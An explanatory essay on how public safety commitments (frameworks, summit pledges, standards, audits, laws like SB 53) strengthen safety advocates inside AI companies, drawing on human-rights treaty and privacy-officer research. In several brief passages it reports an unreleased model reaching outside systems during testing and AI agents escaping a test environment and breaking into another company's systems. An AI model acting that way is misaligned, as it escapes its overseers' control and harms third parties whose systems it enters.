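# External commitments as leverage for safety advocates inside AI companies

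## Safety staff, their limited authority and the promises companies make

AI companies make safety promises to outsiders, called external commitments, either voluntarily or because a legislature requires them. They publish policies on how they will test new models, sign pledges at government summits, work towards certification, give outside evaluators access and accept legal duties. Outsiders mostly want to know whether a company will keep these commitments, but some employees can also use them in internal disagreements. For example, a researcher who wants two more weeks to test a model can cite a commitment to a manager who wants to launch on Tuesday.

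Safety advocates are staff in safety, policy, security and ethics who argue inside the company for precautions that take time or money. Some test models for dangerous abilities. Others write policy, protect the company's systems from theft, or check whether products treat users unfairly. A few are very worried about AI. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. He leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether models behave as intended, and he continued to work there after giving that estimate.

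### What they argue about

Most of the disputes are about dates and resources. The release date is an obvious source of conflict, since a test that finds a problem late can delay the launch. The same conflict arises less visibly over testing time, because people who receive a model a few days before launch have little chance of finding a fault and almost none of getting it fixed.

Safety work also competes for computing power, because chips that run safety monitors can't also train the next model or serve customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Asking for even a small share of a large AI company's computing budget means asking for a lot of money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion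 in eleven months.

Security also costs money and slows researchers down. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Limits on what a model will do, and on who may use it for what, can lose a company customers. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts rated nine AI companies.

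In all of these disputes, the precaution has definite, early drawbacks, but its benefit is usually that a harm doesn't happen, which is very hard to show.

### Advice without a veto

Safety advocates usually advise on release decisions that other people make. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for each model the policy covers and recommends whether to release it and with what safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, may accept or reject the recommendation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the policy. The board may reverse leadership's decision, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

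In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override its safety group. The case for keeping that power is that someone has to weigh the risks testers see against matters they don't see, and that executives might bypass a group that could block launches indefinitely. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not establish which internal body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask every AI company who can stop a system, as opposed to recommending a stop or requesting a delay.

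The clearest account of doing this work without authority comes from an interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and secured 25 interviews. Of these, 21 were mainly with current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies, and four were with machine-learning staff who had no ethics role. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

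The main difficulty for the ethics workers interviewed was that they had no authority to require a change before a launch. They found product teams broadly agreeable, even keen, but that agreement was not binding, so they relied on charm, allies and good timing. One of them, whom the study calls Dave, would find out who had influence on a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation.

Launch deadlines were the first obstacle for safety staff. Executives set the dates and product managers controlled the time and money, so recommendations that threatened the schedule tended to be rejected. One interviewee, Sam, remembered the response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams also asked for advice late, often after they had finished training a model, when changes were most expensive.

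Metrics also caused trouble, because companies set goals for revenue or monthly users and ethics work rarely improved either. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to prove that leaving a product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that concrete. When ethics workers offered engineers a tool for checking fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

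The third obstacle was constant reorganization. James had three bosses in three months. Every reshuffle weakened people whose only power came from personal relationships. The problem persists, though outsiders can find it hard to tell what a reshuffle changes. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

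Because there was no procedure for handling objections, employees who raised them took a personal risk. Sam told the interviewer it was dangerous to be "very loud" in calling for a product to slow down. Dave left a company where he had founded the ethics work after realizing that if a serious problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Ali and colleagues found that the burden fell hardest on people from marginalized backgrounds, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

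These findings apply only partly to the staff who now test frontier models, the most capable ones, for catastrophic risks. The interviews dealt largely with fairness and similar concerns, they came from people willing to talk, and the study appeared before the current safety policies had spread. OpenAI's advisory group has a written role in the launch process, which most of the interviewees would have wanted, but it still lacks the power that they said they lacked.

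A few interviewees worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, which automatically sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked the system. Interviewees generally agreed that outside regulation would make executives take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. Several wanted legal standards because these would settle what they were supposed to be asking for.

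### Five kinds of promise

External commitments come in five kinds, which differ in who writes the words and in who can object when the company ignores them.

The most distinctive commitment is the company's own frontier safety framework, a published policy on how it will test its strongest models and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's version, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat, and the company must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

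Pledges to governments are usually shorter and looser. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a framework, and four more joined later. Seven companies had already made a pledge to the White House in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that this pledge left open how test results would affect release decisions.

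With a technical standard, an outside body writes the requirements and the company commits to meeting them, and an auditor often checks that it does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It also names ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, but only as informing the company's approach, which is a much weaker promise than certification.

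A company can also agree to let an outsider examine or rate it. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions.

The last kind is a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to The National Law Review, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The company still chooses most of the wording, but it is legally required to follow what it publishes.

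One document can therefore serve as several kinds of promise at once. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* itself and uses it to meet both the California law and a European Union code of practice. Company practice can also shape the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills on frontier AI, found that the most ambitious bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. A commitment that a safety team drafts voluntarily may, a few years later, be close to what the law requires of everyone.

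METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest full count, lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number had more than doubled within the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025), and it may have grown again since the California duty took effect. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral, which had signed the Seoul pledge, to publish a full one.

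The twelve documents also promise quite different things. By METR's tally, all of them contain some provision for accountability, but only nine give conditions for halting a release and only eight give conditions for halting development. Some give only one of the two, and Cohere's is the only one that gives neither, so a safety advocate at Cohere can cite the company's framework but can't point to a condition in it for stopping work.

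### Structures for show

Even a strict framework may leave daily work unchanged. Sociologists call this gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does decoupling, and the classic account is a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". As Ali and colleagues summarize the theory, organizations under outside pressure adopt formal structures to look legitimate, but those structures may fit badly with the work people have to do. The organization then keeps the two apart by leaving goals vague and letting the work go on where managers don't see it. This doesn't require anyone to lie. A school principal may adopt a programme to improve teaching and believe in it, but seldom be in the classroom to see whether anyone teaches differently.

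Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two versions of the gap. In the first, the policy exists but people don't follow it, as when a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and skips the tests. In the second, people follow the policy faithfully but it has little effect on the result, as when a company runs every test on time, files every report, and launches on the date it had fixed beforehand. The second version is harder to catch because the staff are visibly busy and the records are in order. Bromley and Powell expected it to be more common where outcomes are hard to measure and where people inside the organization champion an outside cause, and both conditions describe safety work well.

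Still, even a structure adopted for show needs staff, and some of them will take the job seriously. Ali and colleagues treat their interviewees as a kind of entrepreneur, trying to close the gap between policy and practice from within. An external commitment may give such people the authority they otherwise lack, or it may just give them more paperwork. When does a promise to outsiders change whose view prevails within the company?

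Even when a company does what it promised, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether the promise was the reason. In August 2026, as its unreleased model Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek reported. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met the threshold. The company's safety framework, which executives were rewriting in the same weeks, may have prompted the pause. But AI agents had also recently escaped OpenAI's test environment and broken into parts of another company's systems, and executives might well have paused for that reason alone.

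## How a promise to outsiders changes an argument inside

A manager can overrule a safety advocate without disputing any fact. Both may accept that a new model has a small chance of helping someone do serious harm, but the manager may care more about the launch. An external commitment can change that decision without changing the manager's priorities, because it adds drawbacks to launching. It can also bring in colleagues who would otherwise have stayed out of the argument.

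The best-studied parallel is the human rights treaty. Governments sign these treaties with one another but rarely punish each other for breaking them, because they would lose trade or allies and gain little. Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that the treaties matter anyway, because they strengthen people inside the country who already wanted what the treaty requires. Safety advocates are in a similar position when their company makes a promise that hardly anyone outside can enforce.

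### Embarrassment and escalation

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain in a negotiation by giving up some of their freedom. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house but want to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to them, so $16,000 has become their real limit.

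A safety advocate can use a published promise in much the same way. If the advocate says "I'd like us to run this test," colleagues can haggle over how long the test takes and whether a shorter one would do. They have less to haggle over if the advocate can say "We told the public we would run it," because the advocate has no power to release the company from its word. Unlike Schelling's buyer, who makes a binding commitment himself, the advocate benefits from one that executives made for the company. The executives may have signed for their own reasons, such as heading off a law, without expecting a researcher to quote the document at a launch meeting.

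Simmons distinguishes the difficulty of making a promise from the penalty for breaking it. When a promise is hard to make, the governments that make it are mostly those that already meant to comply. Only the penalty for breaking it gives a reluctant government a reason to behave differently. She also doubts that damage to a government's reputation abroad is a strong penalty for human rights violations, because they are hard for foreigners to see and a government that mistreats prisoners may still be a reliable trading partner.

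Both doubts apply to AI companies. Outsiders can't see when a company skips a test, and a customer who buys a coding tool may not care if the skipped test was about biology. Embarrassment works best when the company needs the people who would be angry, and when those people are likely to find out.

Once a company has made a promise to outsiders, escalation (taking a disagreement to someone more senior) can work even if no outsider ever finds out. Before the promise, an objection to a launch is one employee's view of the priorities, and a product manager is entitled to reject it. Afterwards, the company has adopted the goal and everyone involved knows it. Rejecting the objection now means departing from official policy, which a product manager may have no authority to do, so the advocate can reasonably ask who will approve the exception.

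Simmons borrows the term "rightful resistance" for this tactic from the political scientist Kevin O'Brien, who studied how people press a claim by citing the laws and stated values of those in power. The tactic often depends on finding an official who is sympathetic, or at least embarrassed. In a company, that might be the executive who signed the pledge. Simmons also points out that excuses become less convincing once a government has "explicitly and voluntarily agreed to the contrary". Likewise, "We don't have time for this" is harder to write in an email to the chief executive than to say to a researcher in a corridor.

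Suppose a manager values shipping a product now, instead of waiting for another round of tests, at 10 units and puts the expected harm at 2 units. A safety advocate might put the harm at 15, but the advocate doesn't decide, so the product ships.

Now suppose the company has publicly pledged to finish the tests first. If it breaks the pledge, there is a 0.3 chance that someone exposes the breach, which would bring a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 6. The advocate will also escalate, and the manager will lose another 3 through delay and reduced goodwill.

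| Situation | What the manager counts | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | Harm 2 | 2 | Ships |
| Pledge, 0.3 chance of exposure | Harm 2, exposure 6, escalation 3 | 11 | Waits |
| Pledge, 0.1 chance of exposure | Harm 2, exposure 2, escalation 3 | 7 | Ships |
| Company rewords the pledge first | Harm 2, rewording 4 | 6 | Ships |

The manager's estimate of the harm stays at 2, so the advocate can win without persuading anyone that the product is dangerous. But the chance of exposure has to be fairly high. Harm and escalation add up to 5, so the expected loss from exposure must be more than the remaining 5. Since exposure would mean a loss of 20, its chance must be above 0.25. Without escalation, it would have to be above 0.4.

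Rewording the pledge is easier. It has a cost of 4 and lets the company ship the product however closely outsiders are watching. Even when exposure is unlikely, rewording is slightly better than breaking the pledge (6 against 7). The manager would prefer to wait only if rewording cost more than 8. A pledge that anyone can check is therefore little use to the advocate if the company can easily rewrite it.

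Real managers don't have these numbers, and the person who gains the 10 may not be the one who loses the 20. A product manager may get the credit for a launch while the chief executive answers to reporters and regulators for the broken promise. Escalation then takes up the manager's time and also moves the decision to someone who would bear the embarrassment.

### Expertise, budgets and allies

Promises can also change who has day-to-day influence in the company. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) explained power in terms of departments instead of individual bosses. In their theory, a department gains power partly by handling uncertainty for other departments. The sociologist Michel Crozier had described an example in French tobacco factories, where work was so routine that machine breakdowns were almost the only unpredictable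 events. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them influence well above their rank.

An external commitment can leave a product team unsure what it has to do. The team may not know whether a modified version of an old model counts as a new one that needs testing, or whether an outside assessor will accept a test the team designed itself. Someone who has read the standard closely and talked to the people who apply it can answer such questions and save the team weeks of work. This gives product teams a selfish reason to consult that person early. Most of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had no such help to offer and relied on charm and good timing.

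Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman tested the theory in small health organizations in 1988. According to their abstract on ScienceGate, a department's power depends on how central it is to the flow of work and how hard it is to replace, as well as on handling uncertainty. A safety team that writes an annual report nobody else needs is not central. It's also easy to replace if an outside law firm can interpret the promise equally well.

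The evidence for the theory is also mixed. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) tested a modified version on 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support. Saunders's version also took into account whether a department controls what others depend on. In an AI company, a team that runs the required tests has more of that control than one that comments on the results.

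A promise may strengthen the lawyers first. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One interviewee recommended using the legal department "as the arbitrator", explaining that if a single lawyer said regulation required something, no amount of executive disagreement could stop it. This helps the ethics worker, but only as long as the lawyer agrees.

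A promise to outsiders also helps safety advocates get budget and headcount. A manager who asks for three engineers to "work on safety" is competing with every other good cause in the company. If the engineers are needed to produce a document the company must publish in March, the manager can point to a deadline and an obvious consequence if nobody does the work. People in AI policy call such a public promise a forcing function because it makes a company do safety work it would otherwise postpone. Ahlawat and colleagues found teams whose job was to document models for legal compliance or to reduce unfairness in how advertisements reached people. Anthropic has said that its framework helps structure discussions about headcount and timelines.

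Simmons describes a similar effect on governments. When a government never mentions a reform, nobody can tell whether it opposes the reform or is just busy. Once a treaty on the subject is open for signature, silence starts to look like opposition. Even governments that favoured the reform may then give it higher priority, which is why she rejects the common view that treaties have no effect on countries that already agreed with them. The same could be true of executives who sincerely support safety testing but have never got round to funding it.

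A promise also helps scattered sympathizers ask for the same thing. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only advantage was that each person expected the other to think of it. Inside an AI company, ten people may want more caution before a launch but disagree on whether to ask for longer testing, a smaller release or an outside review. If the company has promised an outside review, all ten can ask for that, even if most would have preferred something else.

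India's National Commission for Women, a public body set up in 1990, already wanted better treatment for women when India ratified the United Nations convention on discrimination against women in 1993. After ratification, the commission pressed the government for specific programmes by citing the convention, which the government had now accepted.

The allies don't have to share the advocates' motives or believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Simmons notes that a treaty can turn a group that favours rights into a larger group that favours compliance, including lawyers, opponents of the government and businesses that worry about foreign trade. An AI company has equivalents. A salesperson who has told a bank that the company follows a certain standard doesn't want to retract the claim, and a lawyer may worry that a false public statement will lead to a lawsuit.

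Simmons expected treaties to help most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. She reasoned that people organize when success would be worth a lot and looks possible. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in a treaty, while citizens of a harsh dictatorship risk prison for demanding them. By analogy, a promise should matter most in a company whose executives are divided or undecided about safety. Safety staff who can already stop a launch hardly need the promise, and few will dare to quote it if executives punish anyone who objects. Nobody has tested this on AI companies.

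### Empty promises

The treaty research also contains a serious warning. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government yearly on a five-point scale covering political murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment. They compared these scores with how many of six main human rights treaties the country had ratified, allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and the country's past record.

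Governments that had ratified more treaties behaved no better, and if anything worse. In the model's estimates, a typical dictatorship with no treaties, and no citizens in international campaign groups and similar bodies, had a 32% chance of practising widespread repression. The same dictatorship with all six treaties had a 46% chance. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggested that some governments ratified as "window dressing" and then used their new respectability to deflect critics, who found it harder to press a government that had just ratified the treaties.

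Links to outside organizations, by contrast, were associated with less repression. Among dictatorships that had ratified all six treaties, the estimated chance of widespread repression fell from 46% to 37% with strong links. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that the treaties did nothing directly, but that campaigners could use the treaties' principles to shame governments into behaving better. They called this a "paradox of empty promises."

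The finding that ratification does harm is weaker than the finding that outside links help. The harmful effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between years, while the benefit of outside links remained. The study also could not determine whether ratifying made governments worse or whether governments that were already getting worse happened to ratify.

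Later work challenged the measurements. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argued that the organizations monitoring human rights had become stricter, so a government that behaved as before would get a worse report. After he corrected for this, countries that ratified treaties showed more respect for human rights. Simmons, using different methods, had also found improvements on average. The claim that treaties make things worse now looks doubtful, though the evidence for a benefit still rests on comparing countries that chose to ratify with those that did not.

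Advocates who use a promise well might also provoke a reaction. Conrad and Ritter (2014) argued that treaties encourage people to organize, which threatens leaders and gives them more reason to repress, while effective courts give them less reason to by making lawsuits more likely. In a company, the comparable risk is that an executive who is tired of hearing the pledge quoted could reorganize the team that quotes it. The team's protection therefore has to come from someone outside that executive's control.

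For a safety advocate, the more useful result of the 2005 study is that links to outside organizations that could publicize a breach seemed to help. There was little sign that a signature alone changed anything. In the invented example, these organizations raise the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.3.

### Minimum viable ethics

There is less evidence from technology companies, but it shows which arguments product teams accept. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers at eight companies. Half worked at social media companies and the rest at companies that sell to businesses. Most of them had no product of their own and had to find teams willing to work with them. One scientist joined a major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already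 had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Appeals to regulation worked best. Staff told product teams that a change would avoid an expensive lawsuit or prepare the company for an upcoming law. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, this worked because it made a speculative harm concrete. A product team could picture a regulator and a fine much more easily than an injury to a future user.

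The other everyday argument was product quality. Staff presented unfairness as an inconsistent experience for users, and false or abusive output as a reason for customers to leave. Some did this to avoid a debate about values that they expected to lose, but others sincerely thought an ethical product and a good product were the same thing. Staff also had much more freedom to act during a crisis, such as an election or a press scandal. One engineer's emergency method for sorting sensitive content grew into a lasting project.

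Companies' own ethical principles are missing from this list of winning arguments, although several of the companies had published some. This suggests that voluntary promises may give advocates little leverage, but the comparison isn't exact. Those principles were mostly abstract, while a frontier safety framework that specifies a test and what must happen if a model fails it is closer in form to a regulation. The study also left out legal and policy teams and predates most of the frameworks.

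Success had a drawback, because work that matched a law or improved the product went ahead but other work seldom did. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. One product manager who worked on fairness said that if work addressed no legal risk and would badly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team switched to compliance. This person felt that the team was now doing right by the company, but not by the people who would use its products.

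The quality argument also had a weakness, because it depended on numbers of users. When an engineer wanted to promote local civic information, a product team resisted because it saw only a "little sliver of content", too small to affect its main goals. After enough of these refusals, some staff stopped asking for things they expected to be denied.

A frontier safety framework could narrow attention in the same way. If it names biological weapons and cyberattacks, the tests for those will get staff and computing time. Someone worried about a danger it leaves out may be worse off than before, since colleagues can reply that the company has a safety policy and the policy doesn't include that danger.

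Even the work that got done often stopped at measurement. The interviewees had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring problems didn't delay launches. One team got a fairness score built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the score routinely. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," an interviewee said. Ahlawat and colleagues expected laws that only require procedures to have the same weakness, since the company would still decide what to do about the results. They wanted lawmakers to write specific standards, with real penalties for missing them.

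## Choosing open or exact wording: the evidence from privacy officers

A law meant to make drivers careful can require "safe driving" or set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, uses this example to distinguish open standards from exact rules. External commitments can take either form. An AI company can promise "adequate" safeguards, or it can promise that a named executive will sign a test report ten days before release.

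Exact wording, such as "ten days", is easier to quote in an argument because its meaning is clear. Open wording, such as "adequate", has to be interpreted by someone. If the company gives that job to a safety advocate, the advocate gets a say in every launch. A manager who wants to keep the release date will probably decide that whatever the company has already done is adequate.

There is little evidence from AI companies on how to choose between open and exact wording, but privacy officers have worked under both since the 1990s. Researchers who interviewed them and their colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions.

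### Officers who gained from open rules

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley professors, interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. The professors describe the early privacy managers as junior people with little expertise or influence. In important areas, these managers' companies had almost no privacy policies, and staff didn't follow the ones that existed. By 2011, some of the managers' successors were senior executives.

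American privacy law at the time was a patchwork of statutes, and no agency was dedicated to enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in general, used its power to punish "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Those words contain no detail about personal data, so companies needed people who could study the FTC's settlements, listen to campaigners and reporters, and predict what would cause trouble next. Bamberger and Mulligan found that these pressures had shifted companies' attention beyond formal steps, such as getting users to click a consent button, towards avoiding uses of data that customers wouldn't expect. They argued that reformers should keep the flexibility that had allowed this shift.

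Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, drew on more than 100 interviews with privacy officers, regulators and engineers in five countries. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that leading companies in the United States and Germany had senior privacy officers who took part in strategy. In France, regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, so the officers had little to interpret and held lower-level jobs. Privacy leads in the United Kingdom also came from lower levels of management. Spanish officers concentrated on compliance and government relations and had much less contact with business teams. The findings were a surprise, since many people had assumed that weaker American law made American companies lag behind European ones.

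Bamberger and Mulligan call the privacy officer's job in the stronger companies a boundary-spanning role, in which the officer brings outside demands into the company and translates them into company practice. One interviewee described it as "thinking around corners". This fits the theory of Hickson and colleagues that a department gains power by handling uncertainty for others. A detailed rulebook removes much of that uncertainty, so the company has one less reason to include the privacy officer in meetings.

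However, influence with senior leaders can make daily work harder. Mulligan and Bamberger reported in *The Modern Privacy Function* that privacy officers in US federal agencies needed the trust of project staff to get into early meetings. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one officer said. Mulligan and Bamberger also doubted that a law requiring companies to appoint a privacy chief would be enough to produce a strong one.

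The comparison between countries doesn't isolate the effect of wording. France, Spain and Germany all worked under the same European directive, yet their companies behaved differently. Germany and the United States both had strong officers under very different systems of regulation. In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) described Spanish officers as "rule bound and isolated", but called their own early lessons from the three European countries tentative. They also thought the content of the law mattered, and told Solove that parts of it had done a great deal to make companies appoint powerful officers.

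The most likely reading is that privacy officers gain influence when they help decide what the rules require. Open wording makes that possible but doesn't ensure that the company will consult them.

### Yahoo after Shi Tao

Bamberger and Mulligan begin their book with Yahoo, a company that changed its behaviour. In 2004 it gave the Chinese government information identifying Shi Tao, a dissident journalist, who then went to prison. Human rights and journalism groups condemned Yahoo, and it faced lawsuits. At a hearing, a member of Congress called its leaders moral "pygmies".

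A few years later the US National Security Agency demanded customer information from Yahoo, and the company fought the demand in the secret court that oversees such surveillance. In Bamberger and Mulligan's account, the law had not changed, but Yahoo had since given more resources and authority to its privacy staff and to the staff who dealt with law enforcement. It had also started a programme on business and human rights and supported related initiatives outside the company. When the demand arrived, some employees had the job of treating it as a human rights question as well as a legal one.

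One such initiative was the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies promise human rights groups, investors and academics that they will protect users against improper government demands. Yahoo was a founding member, but the initiative launched in October 2008, two months after an appeals court ruled against Yahoo in the surveillance case, so membership can't explain why the company went to court. Yahoo had been negotiating the initiative's principles since at least early 2007, and those talks may have had some influence on the decision, but that is a guess.

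The scandal is another possible explanation. Yahoo's executives had good reason to avoid a second one, and challenging the US government in an American court is much safer than defying the Chinese police. The new staff probably helped, but a single case can't establish how much. Still, human rights principles are worded very openly, and they had a better chance of affecting a decision at Yahoo once the company employed people to apply them.

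### When company routines become the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the fullest account of how open wording goes wrong. She asked why so much workplace inequality remained fifty years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Part of her answer was legal endogeneity, the process by which companies' own compliance routines come to define what courts and regulators think the law requires. As Waldman explains it, the process has six stages.

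The Civil Rights Act is an open law because it bans discrimination by employers without defining discrimination or setting out how judges should recognize it. Personnel managers and company lawyers interpret the law for their employer, and they tend to present it as a risk of lawsuits instead of a duty to treat people equally. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a 2018 review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, Dobbin adds that these experts have a reason to exaggerate the risk, because worried executives adopt more of the measures the experts recommend.

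Next, the experts try to reduce the risk by writing an anti-discrimination policy, appointing a diversity officer and setting up a complaints procedure. Their counterparts at other companies hear about these measures at conferences and copy them. The measures can do real good, but a company can also leave the policy unenforced or give the diversity officer no power. The result is symbolic compliance, or box-ticking, in which the company signals obedience to the law without achieving the law's purpose.

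The company then begins to decide what the law means from day to day. An employee who thinks she lost a promotion because of her sex goes to the diversity officer rather than a judge. In-house lawyers and a review team hear the complaint under procedures the company wrote. The law's aim can also become diluted. Managers began to speak of "diversity", which in some versions included dress style as well as race.

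These procedures then discourage employees from going to court. According to research that Edelman reviewed, people who see an equal-opportunity notice are less likely to spot discrimination around them. Employees' lawyers may also advise them to drop a case against a company with an impressive diversity programme.

In the last stage, judges accept the company's measures as evidence, so companies help to set the standard that courts apply to them. Judges first only mention the measures in their opinions, then treat them as relevant, and eventually some treat having a complaints procedure as enough to show that the employer didn't discriminate. In 1998 the Supreme Court confirmed that employers could use such a procedure as part of a defence against some harassment claims.

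*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more willing over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such measures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the company's measures without checking whether they worked. The pattern was especially strong among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

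In a 2000 case, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. The company's policy told her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not guarantee her protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these problems but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

The statistics don't prove that the policies decided the cases, because a judge who already favours the employer may mention a complaints procedure simply to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues allowed for the judge's politics, the type of claim and many other differences, but they couldn't tell from the written opinions which conclusion a judge reached first.

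Some commitments with more exact terms did better. Krieger and colleagues cite research on agreements in which companies accepted goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and the government held them accountable. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Some common measures may have harmed minority groups.

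AI safety could follow the same path as civil rights, since state laws on frontier AI already tend to mirror industry practice. If the first few companies take "adequate testing" to mean a week of tests, a regulator may later find it hard to ask for a month.

### Paper trails in place of privacy

Waldman found an earlier stage of the same process in privacy. The FTC punished companies for failing to give "adequate" notice of how they used data, but it never defined the word. It also settled only about ten privacy cases a year, so a company could rely on its own interpretation for a long time before anyone objected. A frontier safety framework that calls for "adequate" safeguards likewise leaves room for the company to decide what the word means.

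Companies filled the gap by keeping records. One compliance executive told Waldman, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us", and eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals interviewed agreed with that description. A former Google employee remembered a manager announcing that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Software companies sold templates and checklists to meet the demand. A trade association's directory of such vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018.

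Outside checks could be just as superficial. Under a 2011 settlement, the FTC required Google to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. In the first report, the assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence.

Exact wording doesn't by itself stop a company from complying only on paper, because if a rule requires a document, the company can satisfy it by producing the document. The GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in certain ways. The assessment should help the company decide whether to go ahead, but a company can decide first, complete the assessment afterwards and keep it for the regulator.

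Even so, several privacy chiefs told Waldman that they wanted more specific rules. One said that clear guidance would make it much easier to argue for privacy inside the company, because a privacy chief could go to the executives and say, "look, we have to do this". A former privacy chief in Chicago explained that without such rules, pushing the chief executive too far could mean being shut out of important decisions.

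These two accounts are consistent. A strict interpretation of an open rule can look like the officer's personal preference, and an annoyed executive may ignore it, but an executive who wants to break an exact rule has to find a reason. This advantage of exact wording is easy to miss in Bamberger and Mulligan's work because the officers they studied in the United States and Germany were already senior enough for executives to listen to them.

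### How far both accounts can be right

Some of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers talked to. Bamberger and Mulligan's American study focused on a small group of privacy chiefs, nine by Waldman's count, whom others in the industry admired. Interviewing them shows what a strong officer can do but gives little evidence of how many companies have one. The officers may also have overestimated their own influence, as most people would when describing their job.

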